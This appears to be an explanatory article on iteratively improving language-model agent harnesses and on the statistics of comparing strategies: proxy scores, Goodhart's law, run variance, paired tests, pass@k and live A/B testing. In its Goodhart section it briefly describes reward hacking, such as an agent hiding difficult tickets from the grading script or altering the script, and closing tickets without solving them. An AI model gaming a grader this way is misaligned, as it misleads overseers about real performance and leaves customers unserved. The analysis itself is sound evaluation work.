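# Testing and improving language-model agent strategies over repeated runs, and the risk of optimising a proxy score

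## The improvement loop and its score

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reacting to what they return. A developer can improve an agent without retraining the model by editing the instructions, tools or control code around it, running the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeping whichever scores higher. Researchers have built many systems that repeat this process dozens of times, usually with a second language model writing the edits. The weakness of this method is that the score comes from a limited set of tasks, so it is only a proxy for how well the agent will do its real work, and it becomes a less reliable one as it is repeatedly used to choose between versions.

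### Agent, harness and strategy

The harness is the prompts, tools, memory, checks and control code around a model, which a developer can edit without retraining the model. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, sort its work into seven functions, which range from preparing the model's input to handing jobs to subagents and enforcing permissions. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold difference in performance on one benchmark between harnesses around the same model. According to Wei and colleagues, editing the harness can cost less than training, works on models that a company offers only over the internet, and produces text and code that a person can read and compare across versions.

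A strategy is one fixed configuration of the harness. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. Two runs of the same strategy on the same task can end differently because language models usually generate text with some randomness. A grader gives each run a score. The grader may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check code), an answer key, a person or another language model.

### One turn of the loop

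In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that answers customers' tickets. The agent can look up orders, send replies, issue refunds and close tickets. The shop revises the agent's prompt ten times, without changing the model or the tools, and uses 280 old tickets to do so and to test the results. A proposer, here a language model, writes each new version and may read the agent's runs on 30 of the tickets, called the search tasks. Another 50 form the selection set, on which the shop scores each new version to decide whether to keep it. (Some papers call this the dev or validation set.) The last 200 are held-out tasks, which the shop uses neither to write prompts nor to choose between them. The grader is a script that passes a run if the ticket ends up closed and any refund followed the shop's rules.

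The prompt now in use, called the incumbent, passes 31 of the 50 selection tickets, or 62%. A turn of the loop starts with the incumbent's runs on the search tickets, where it fails 12 out of 30. The proposer reads the records of those 12 runs and finds that in five of them the agent gave a refund without checking the order date. It writes a candidate, a proposed replacement for the incumbent, with one extra line telling the agent to check the order date before refunding. The shop runs the candidate on the 50 selection tickets. The candidate passes six that the incumbent failed and fails three that the incumbent passed, so it scores 34, or 68%.

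Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the measured gain as

Δ̂ = (1/n) Σ [r(c′, xᵢ) − r(c, xᵢ)]

where c is the incumbent, c′ the candidate, x₁ to xₙ are the selection tasks, and r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Tickets on which both prompts pass, or both fail, drop out of the sum. The whole case for the new line therefore rests on nine tickets, and the gain is (6 − 3)/50, or 6 points.

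An acceptance rule determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, the shop keeps the best-scoring candidate if it beats the incumbent by any margin. The first candidate scores 34 against the incumbent's 31, so it becomes the new incumbent, and the next turn starts from its failures. The second candidate scores 33, so the shop drops it. By the end of the tenth turn, the shop has accepted the first, third, sixth and ninth revisions, with 34, 36, 39 and 40 passes, and its logged pass rate has risen from 62% to 80%. Some loops write several candidates in each turn (four, in the experiments of Hu and Tang) and compare the best one with the incumbent.

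Reading full records of earlier runs can help a proposer write better harnesses. Lee and colleagues varied what their proposer could see on a text-classification problem. Given only the code and scores of earlier candidates, it wrote harnesses with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding model-written summaries raised the median to 34.9%, and access to the full records of the runs raised it to 50.0%. But those records also contain details of the tasks. If the same tasks are used for both search and selection, a proposer that learns more about why the agent failed also learns more about the questions on which the agent will be scored.

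The improvement loop must not change the grader. In Wei and colleagues' scheme, a candidate may rewrite its own internal checks, such as a step in which the agent reviews its draft, but it may not change the final assessment or the records used for that assessment.

### What existing systems edit, and how they choose

The shop edits one text and keeps one incumbent. Most published systems go further on at least one of these counts.

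*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edits only prompts. It runs a prompt on a small batch of training tasks, then shows the records and the grader's comments to a language model, which rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set. Later rewrites can start from any prompt with the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt dominates it. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average. Across four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average. A version that always rewrote the current best prompt gained 6.1 points and tended to get stuck on that prompt.

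MIPROv2 edits a prompt's instructions and worked examples together. It is part of DSPy, a software library for building programs out of language-model calls, and is based on a method that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. According to DSPy's documentation page, *MIPROv2*, the optimiser collects examples that the program already gets right, has a model write a set of instructions, and then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict what to try next. It tests most combinations on small batches, scores the most promising on the full validation set every few trials, and returns the one with the best full score. Because the instructions are written before the search begins, the search results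 cannot be used to improve them, a shortcoming that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge in this kind of search.

Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues' system, edits a whole harness written as a single Python program. Its proposer is a coding agent that can open the code, scores and run records of every earlier candidate and build on any of them, so there is no incumbent in the shop's sense. The run records and scores come from the same tasks. The system keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all objectives together, such as accuracy and input length, and runs these on a final test whose results the proposer never sees. A typical search covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

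*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code around a frozen model, so the agent is also the proposer. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replace the proof with a benchmark score. Every new agent that still runs and can still edit code enters an archive, from which the system draws the next parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. To save money, it tests new agents on 10 tasks, the survivors on 60 and only the strongest on 200. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes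 a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that covers an agent and its descendants together.

An archive or a varied pool makes the search less likely to get stuck on a candidate that did well early. It does not change how candidates are scored, which in all these systems still depends on a finite set of tasks and a particular grader.

### Selection score, held-out accuracy and real performance

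Wei and colleagues call the process of updating a harness "self-evolution" and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established. The shop's log is evidence of self-evolution. To test for self-improvement, the shop runs its first and last prompts on the 200 held-out tickets, then asks its staff to read the same runs and count the customers whose problem the agent actually solved.

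| | First prompt | Last prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set, 50 tickets, script | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
| Held-out tasks, 200 tickets, script | 60% | 67% | 7 points |
| The same 200 tickets, read by staff | 58% | 57% | −1 point |

The score on the selection set is the proxy score, which the loop optimises in place of the performance its owner wants. Hu and Tang use two terms for the gap between this score and held-out accuracy. Inflation is a strategy's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out tasks. It is 2 points for the shop's first prompt and 13 for its last. Overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out tasks. The shop gained 18 points on the selection set and 7 on the held-out tickets, so its overstatement is 11 points. Overstatement always equals the last strategy's inflation minus the first one's, which here is 13 minus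 2.

Some of those 11 points are luck. With a different 50 tickets, or a second run on the same ones, the 40 passes might have been 37, and keeping the highest scorer favours prompts that got lucky. The rest come from fitting the prompt to these particular tickets. A line about one courier's lost parcels helps if that courier appears in several of the 50 tickets, but is useless elsewhere. This can happen even if the proposer never read the selection tickets, because the loop keeps whichever lines raise the score on them.

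Published results show the same drop. Zhang and colleagues scored their agents on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages, during the search. The score rose from 14.0% for the first agent to 38.0% for the best. On the full benchmark, the same two agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The gain was nearly a third smaller, even though the full benchmark includes the 50 tasks used for selection. Smaller selection sets inflate scores more. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops, which used 16 items for selection, the final selection scores were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy.

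The bottom row of the table has a different cause. The shop's sixth revision instructed the agent to close the ticket after every reply. The script marks closed tickets as passes, so the score went up on both the selection set and the held-out tickets, while customers with unsolved problems had to write in again. Exposing this took a second way of judging the runs, since the same script would have graded any additional tickets.

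A grader can score everything it checks correctly and still omit something the owner cares about. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses properties such as safety and robustness, a self-modifying agent could drift further from what people intend with each generation. They treat benchmark gains as necessary but not sufficient evidence of progress.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

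This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

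Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A decision-maker who cannot act on the true goal (G) directly keeps the options that score high on a proxy (M), and the link between M and G then weakens or breaks.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection of noise along with quality. If M equals G plus random error, the option with the highest M probably has a high G and probably also a lucky error, as the shop's last prompt did with its 40 passes. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. Its severity depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a very weak effect when they follow a normal distribution, but when huge errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher M goes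 with a lower G among the top scorers. An improvement loop can make an agent worse even when huge errors are rare. Hu and Tang analyse an idealised case where every proposal does the same small amount of harm and each turn uses fresh selection tasks. Greedy acceptance still accepts some proposals by chance, and each one looks like a gain while held-out performance falls.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the agent outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose the shop's grader gives credit for short replies because customers with ordinary tickets like them. After enough revisions, the agent answers in six words and leaves out the address for returns. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

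In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Closed tickets were a fair sign of settled problems while the agent closed tickets because the problems were settled, but the sixth revision made it close them regardless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings of answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and choosing answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better.

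Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party with its own goals knows the measure and manipulates it. A support agent that pursued a high score for its own sake could move difficult tickets to a queue that the script does not read, or alter the script. The 2022 paper on reward models did not expect this in its own experiments because its models were too weak to manipulate a grader, but that assumption no longer holds for current coding agents. Getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended is usually called reward hacking. It can enter a loop through causal Goodhart, when an edit happens to raise the score and is kept, or through adversarial Goodhart, when the agent looks for a flaw in the grader during a run.

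## Comparing two strategies over repeated runs

The shop's first revision passed 34 tickets to the original prompt's 31, but on a second run the original might have passed 34, or 28. To tell a better prompt from a lucky run, the shop needs to know how much the score varies when the same prompt is rerun on the same tickets.

### Why the same strategy scores differently each time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input gives the same output.

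In practice the output still varies. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server may change the order depending on its hardware and the other requests it is handling. That small difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. An agent's output can also vary because a search engine returns different results or a tool times out. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also identifies grading as a source of variation, since a language model used as a grader can judge the same answer differently on two occasions.

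Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the size of the effect on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two harnesses, which the paper calls scaffolds. Nano-agent is a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym is the one in which DeepSWE-preview was trained. They ran each pair of model and harness at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. With ten runs per task, the twelve configurations produced 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

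| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

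The table gives the mean share of tasks solved and the standard deviation over ten passes through the benchmark. The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who ran it once, made a change that had no effect and ran it again could have reported a gain of 5 points. A false gain that large is unlikely, but smaller ones are common. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per pass, the difference between two passes of an identical agent has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and many papers report improvements of about that size.

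Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between passes, although in theory it should make them repeatable. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and fell in none, but the rises may be chance, because ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. DeepSWE-preview also lost 11 points of accuracy in one harness and 15 in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because the developer then measures a different agent from the one users will get.

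Small differences matter so much because an agent's early words become part of its later input. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token at the model's recommended temperature, and at the 56th at temperature 0, still within the first 1% of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a Python web framework. Both wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then phrased the next sentence differently. One searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

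### Variance between tasks and between runs of one task

A second pass through the same 500 tasks shows only part of the uncertainty, because the developer could also have drawn 500 different tasks. Suppose a strategy solves task i with probability pᵢ, which is close to 1 for easy tasks and close to 0 for hard ones. The between-task variance, B, measures how widely these probabilities are spread. The run variance, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt at a given task. With K runs on each of n tasks, the average score has variance

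(B + W/K) / n

Miller derives this formula by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of similar tasks. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the strategy would get on the whole population.

Adding runs per task shrinks only the W term in the formula, while adding tasks shrinks both terms. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks takes the same total number of runs as running each task twice, but it cuts the variance by half.

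Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no variance between runs. One model always answers the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another always answers the same 52 correctly. Every repeat of the test would show the same 2-point lead. But the number of correct answers varies by about 5 from one random set of 100 questions to the next, so a new set could easily reverse the order. Wang therefore objects to error bars that reflect only the spread between repeated runs. Such error bars are right only if no other tasks matter.

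The figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym give rough estimates of W and B. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a W of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. A single pass-or-fail attempt at a randomly drawn task has a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so B is also about 0.11. One run per task therefore gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 1.6, and a thousand would only reduce it to 1.5. If the shop's agent varies about as much from run to run, two runs of the same prompt on the 50 tickets would typically differ by 3.4 passes, which is more than the difference of 3 on which the shop accepted its first revision.

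A common mistake is to treat repeated runs as if they were new tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs. For DeepSWE-preview, with ten runs per task, this formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points, less than half the correct figure. The intervals reported for the paper's own results are much wider and fit the correct calculation. Treating related tasks as independent also makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for how answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. If 20 of the shop's 50 tickets concern the same courier's delays, they provide less information than 20 unrelated tickets.

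#### Spending a fixed number of runs

For a fixed total of R runs, the formula becomes (K·B + W)/R, which is smallest when K is 1. As long as the developer has unused tasks, a run on a new task reduces the standard error more than another run on an old one. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, for 400 runs with B five times W, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10 tasks. The rule assumes that adding a new task takes no more effort than a rerun, which is often false for agents. The shop's staff must find and check each new ticket, but a rerun takes only computing time. At least a few tasks also need two or more runs, because W and B can't be estimated separately from a single run of each task.

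Mustahsan and colleagues express the split as one number, the intraclass correlation B/(B + W), a measure borrowed from psychology and medicine. It is near 1 when a task almost always ends the same way and near 0 when outcomes depend mostly on the run. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o with web search solved 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from the run. GPT-5 with web search solved 44.2% of them, with a correlation of 0.63. Estimates from few runs are too high because chance variation between runs makes the tasks look more different than they are. For GPT-4o on those hard questions, two runs per task gave 0.43 instead of 0.30.

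A developer can use this number to decide whether extra runs are worthwhile. A real gain in accuracy can come with a lower intraclass correlation, although Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. If the shop's agent used to fail ten tickets every time and a revision lets it solve them half of the time, the agent has improved but become less predictable. In Mustahsan and colleagues' own results on FRAMES, GPT-5 with search beat GPT-4o with search by 77% to 64%, but its correlation was lower, at 0.50 against 0.74. A developer may well want a consistent agent, but consistency is a separate property from average success.

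#### Different versions of the same task

Even a single task can come in many forms. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, rewrote code repositories without changing what the programs do, for instance by renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. They tested four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent made 20 runs on the original repository and one run on each of 20 rewritten versions.

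Each version was deliberately run only once. If success probabilities have variance σ² between versions and the average run variance within a version is ν, then R runs in total, with K on each version, estimate the average success with variance (Kσ² + ν)/R. This is the same formula as for tasks, applied to versions within a task. K = 1 is again the best choice because a run on a new version samples both the variation between versions and the agent's randomness, while a repeat samples only the agent's randomness.

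The rewriting lowered the average success rate in 13 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop, in one of the harnesses, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. The order of the models also depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the simpler harness, and 5.5 in OpenCode. A strategy's lead on one fixed set of repositories may therefore partly reflect how their code happens to be written.

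In the same data, 20 runs reveal little about a single task. Only differences of about 25 points or more could be distinguished from noise, and only 14 of the 432 comparisons on individual tasks showed a difference that clear. A proposer that reads one failed run and concludes that the strategy cannot handle that kind of task has far less evidence than 20 runs provide. The significance tests also treat the 54 tasks as fixed, so they support conclusions about these tasks, not about repositories in general.

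### Paired comparison and McNemar's test

Much of the variation between tasks cancels out if both strategies attempt the same ones, because a hard task lowers both scores without changing the difference between them. Each task counts +1 in the measured gain if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 otherwise. Let q₊ and q₋ be the shares of tasks that count +1 and −1. The expected gain is Δ = q₊ − q₋, and the share of tasks on which the strategies disagree is q = q₊ + q₋.

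The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Since both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, the average square here is simply q. A single task therefore has variance q − Δ², and the measured gain over n tasks has variance

(q − Δ²) / n

Suppose an incumbent strategy solves 60 of 100 tasks, a candidate solves 65 of the same tasks, and their results differ on 25. The candidate must then have solved 15 tasks that the incumbent failed, and failed 10 that the incumbent solved. The variance of the per-task difference is 0.25 − 0.05², or 0.2475, which gives the gain a standard error of 5.0 points. If the two strategies had attempted separate sets of 100 tasks, their variances would add up to 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.4675, and the standard error would be 6.8 points. Using the same tasks for both strategies therefore reduces the standard error by more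 than a quarter without extra runs. Even so, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −5 to +15 points.

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the strategies are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the wins should split about evenly. With n₁₀ wins for the candidate and n₀₁ for the incumbent, the test statistic is

χ² = (|n₁₀ − n₀₁| − 1)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁)

Here it is (5 − 1)²/25, or 0.64, far short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

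The χ² version approximates counts with a smooth curve, which can fail on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on the normal curve usually understate the uncertainty badly when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. McNemar's test doesn't need the approximation, because the coin-toss probabilities are easy to compute exactly. Twenty-five fair tosses split 15 to 10 or more unevenly 42% of the time. The candidate would have to win at least 18 of the 25 to reach the 5% level. The first revision's split was six to three, and equally good prompts would produce a split at least that uneven about half of the time.

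Two runs of the same strategy also disagree on a share of tasks equal to 2W, which is about 22% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. A q of 0.25 can therefore be almost entirely run noise, even if the edit barely changed what the agent does. A q of 0.25 is also realistic. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance on most benchmarks is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. At 60% accuracy, this is 0.24.

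For this reason extra runs help a paired comparison more than they help a single score. With K runs of each strategy on each task, the gain has variance

(ω² + W₁/K + W₂/K) / n

where W₁ and W₂ are the two run variances and ω² measures how much the true difference in success probability varies between tasks. If both strategies in the example have the W of DeepSWE-preview, run noise makes up 0.225 of the total 0.2475, and ω² is only 0.0225. Ten runs on each of the 100 tasks then cut the standard error from 5.0 points to 2.1. One run on each of 1,000 tasks would cut it to 1.6, so new tasks are still the better purchase where they exist.

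Wang's measurements fit this pattern. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one run each can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point, the noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from the runs. Successive versions of one prompt are probably as similar to each other as those two models, though Wang measured models and not harness edits.

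### How many tasks a comparison needs

A comparison can miss a real gain as well as report a false one. Its power is the probability that it detects a real gain of a given size. In the example with 100 tasks, a candidate that is truly 5 points better would reach significance only about 17% of the time, so a developer who required significance would reject most real improvements of that size.

To find a gain of δ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs about

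n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

tasks. The value 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and 0.84 sets the rate of missed gains at 20%. For a 5-point gain with q at 0.25, this is 7.84 × 0.2475/0.0025, or about 776 tasks. Separate task sets for the two strategies would require nearly 1,470 tasks each. Because δ² is in the denominator, small gains are expensive: a 2-point gain takes about 4,900 tasks.

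With repeated runs, the variance from the previous section replaces q − δ². In the example with mostly run noise, ten runs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 776 to about 140, but would require 1,400 runs of each strategy instead of 776. This is worthwhile for a team with few tasks and cheap computing.

In a power calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues, which uses their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine full passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The calculation accounts only for variation between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent that wins after nine passes is probably better on those tasks, but its rival could still do better on a different 500.

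The shop's first revision and the prompt before it had different results on nine of the 50 selection tickets. With that much disagreement, the shop could reliably detect only gains of roughly 16 points, which would require the revision to do better on nearly all nine. Each of the four revisions the shop accepted gained at most three tickets, or 6 points, over the previous prompt.

### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

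The average success rate, or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k do.

A developer can estimate both from m runs per task. If c of them succeed, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas go through every group of k runs among the m and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. For a task with three successes in ten runs, there are 45 possible pairs. In 24 of them at least one run succeeds, so pass@2 is 53%. In three of them both succeed, so pass^2 is 7%. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

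Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, solves 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). Fewer than half of the tasks it solves in a typical run are therefore ones it solves every time in five attempts. Devstral-2, in the same harness at temperature 0, has almost the same pass@1, 35.4%, but its pass@5 is about 60%, which is about seven points higher than DeepSWE-preview's.

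The measures can also rank two prompts in opposite orders. Suppose one prompt has a 0.65 probability of solving each ticket, while another always solves the same 60% of tickets and always fails on the rest.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every ticket with probability 0.65 | 65% | 96% | 27% |
| Always solves the same 60% of tickets | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first prompt scores higher on pass@1 and pass@3 but much lower on pass^3. Wang gives a sharper example for pass@k, in which one model solves every problem 10% of the time and another always solves half of the problems and never the rest. The second model scores five times higher with one attempt per problem, but the first model overtakes it by the seventh attempt and eventually solves every problem.

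The right measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out a successful attempt, such as a formal proof that a program can verify. The shop's agent gets one chance with each customer and cannot take back a wrong refund, so pass@1 matters most. If many customers ask the same question and the shop wants them all to get the right answer, it should also look at pass^k. An improvement loop that selects strategies by pass@k when users get only one attempt will tend to favour variety over dependability.

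### Testing on live traffic

Customers in stored tickets cannot react to a new prompt. In a live A/B test, the shop randomly assigns incoming customers to the incumbent or the candidate, then compares the outcomes. This measures performance on current work, but the results cannot be paired because each conversation happens only once. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% of problems solved would take nearly 1,470 independent conversations for each prompt.

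Cloud providers now sell such comparisons as a service. AWS's developer walkthrough *Run an A/B test with target-based routing* uses a customer-support agent with tools for looking up orders, starting returns and granting discounts. The test sends 80% of sessions to the existing version and 20% to the new one, and automatically scores both for helpfulness.

#### The unit of randomisation

AWS assigns each session, identified by a session number, to one version. Every later request with that number goes to the same version, but a customer who returns the next day in a new session may get the other one. For the shop, this could hide the failure it needs to find. Many of the customers whose tickets the sixth revision closed too early would get the incumbent when they wrote in again. The sixth revision would be credited for quick closures, while the incumbent's score would fall because it had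 to handle the second, angrier messages.

Assigning each customer to a single strategy avoids this, provided the shop also follows each customer's problem across sessions. The analysis should then count customers rather than sessions, because ten sessions with one persistent customer give little evidence about other customers. Questions about one passage do not count as separate evidence for the same reason.

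#### Memory carried between sessions

Many agents store notes for later use. If both versions share a memory, the incumbent can read what the candidate learned, which shrinks the difference between them. The candidate can also leave bad notes that harm the incumbent. The shop should give each version its own copy of the memory, taken at the start of the test. Each customer should stay with one version throughout, because notes about a customer from earlier sessions affect later ones.

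Memory also makes the result depend on how long the agent has been running. A version that takes better notes may do no better in the first week but much better in the fifth. A short test measures the agent when it has few notes, so the shop should plot the difference between versions by week before assuming that a single average will hold.

#### Silent model updates

If a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, comparing last month's score with the old prompt to this month's score with the new one measures the combined effect of the update and the prompt change. Running both prompts side by side mostly solves this, because the update reaches both on the same day. If the update comes partway through the runs, though, each prompt's average still mixes results from two models, and the new prompt may have helped only with the old model.

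The protection is weaker when the two versions use different models, as in AWS's comparison of Claude Sonnet with Claude Opus, because an update to one model changes only one side of the test. Developers can ask for a dated model version where the provider offers one, record the version with every run, and rerun the incumbent on a fixed set of old tickets every few days to catch changes. For the same reason, if the incumbent's 31 passes date from March and the candidate's 34 from May, the shop should run both again.

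#### Repeated looks at the data

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate if the analyst looks once, at a time fixed in advance. Someone who checks regularly and stops at the first significant result has more chances of a false alarm. The rate is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 25% with twenty, and with enough looks a significant difference will eventually appear even between two identical agents.

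AWS's sample code checks the results every five minutes until they are significant, and the accompanying text says that "Polling does not affect statistical validity." But stopping as soon as a result is significant makes a false positive more likely, unless the test allows for early stopping. The walkthrough does not name the test behind its p-values. Its sample output also reports a significant difference (p = 0.032) from 24 sessions with one version and six with the other. Six sessions are a poor basis for any method that relies on the normal curve, and a single unusual customer could change the result. The shop can avoid the problem by first working out how many customers it needs and testing for a gain only when it has reached that number.

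#### Limits on cost and harm

A failed run on a stored ticket wastes a little computing time, but one in a live test may refund the wrong order or lose a customer, so the shop has reason to expose few people to the candidate. An uneven split exposes fewer people but lengthens the test. To detect the rise from 60% to 65%, an even split needs about 2,930 customers in total and sends about 1,470 to the candidate. AWS's 80/20 split needs about 4,510 but sends only about 900 to the candidate.

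Rare harms need separate limits, because an average can rise while a few customers suffer badly. Before the test begins, the shop can cap the refunds the agent may issue without approval, decide how many serious complaints will stop the test, and make sure it can send all traffic back to the incumbent at once. The shop can check for harm often, since stopping early for harm does not lead it to adopt a bad prompt. A clean record is still weak evidence about rare events. If the candidate serves 900 customers without a wrongful refund, the true rate could still be as high as one in 300, or 100 wrongful refunds a year for a shop with 30,000 annual tickets.

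## Why the winning score overstates the gain

Suppose the shop's proposer writes four prompts in one turn, and each would pass 62% of all tickets, the same as the incumbent. The shop scores each prompt on its own random set of 50 tickets. Each score has a standard error of about 7 points. A single prompt's score will be 62% on average, but the highest of the four will average about 69%. If the shop keeps the top scorer, it will therefore tend to log a gain of about 7 points even though none of the prompts is better than the incumbent.

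The winning score tends to overstate the gain because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. This is a case of regressional Goodhart known as the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the winner is often the one that most overestimated how much oil the field held.

### The optimizer's curse and launched A/B tests

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because a worse option is then less likely to get the highest estimate. A 2007 correction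 to the paper gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.) With options one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, so the winning estimate can be far too high even when the choice is usually correct.

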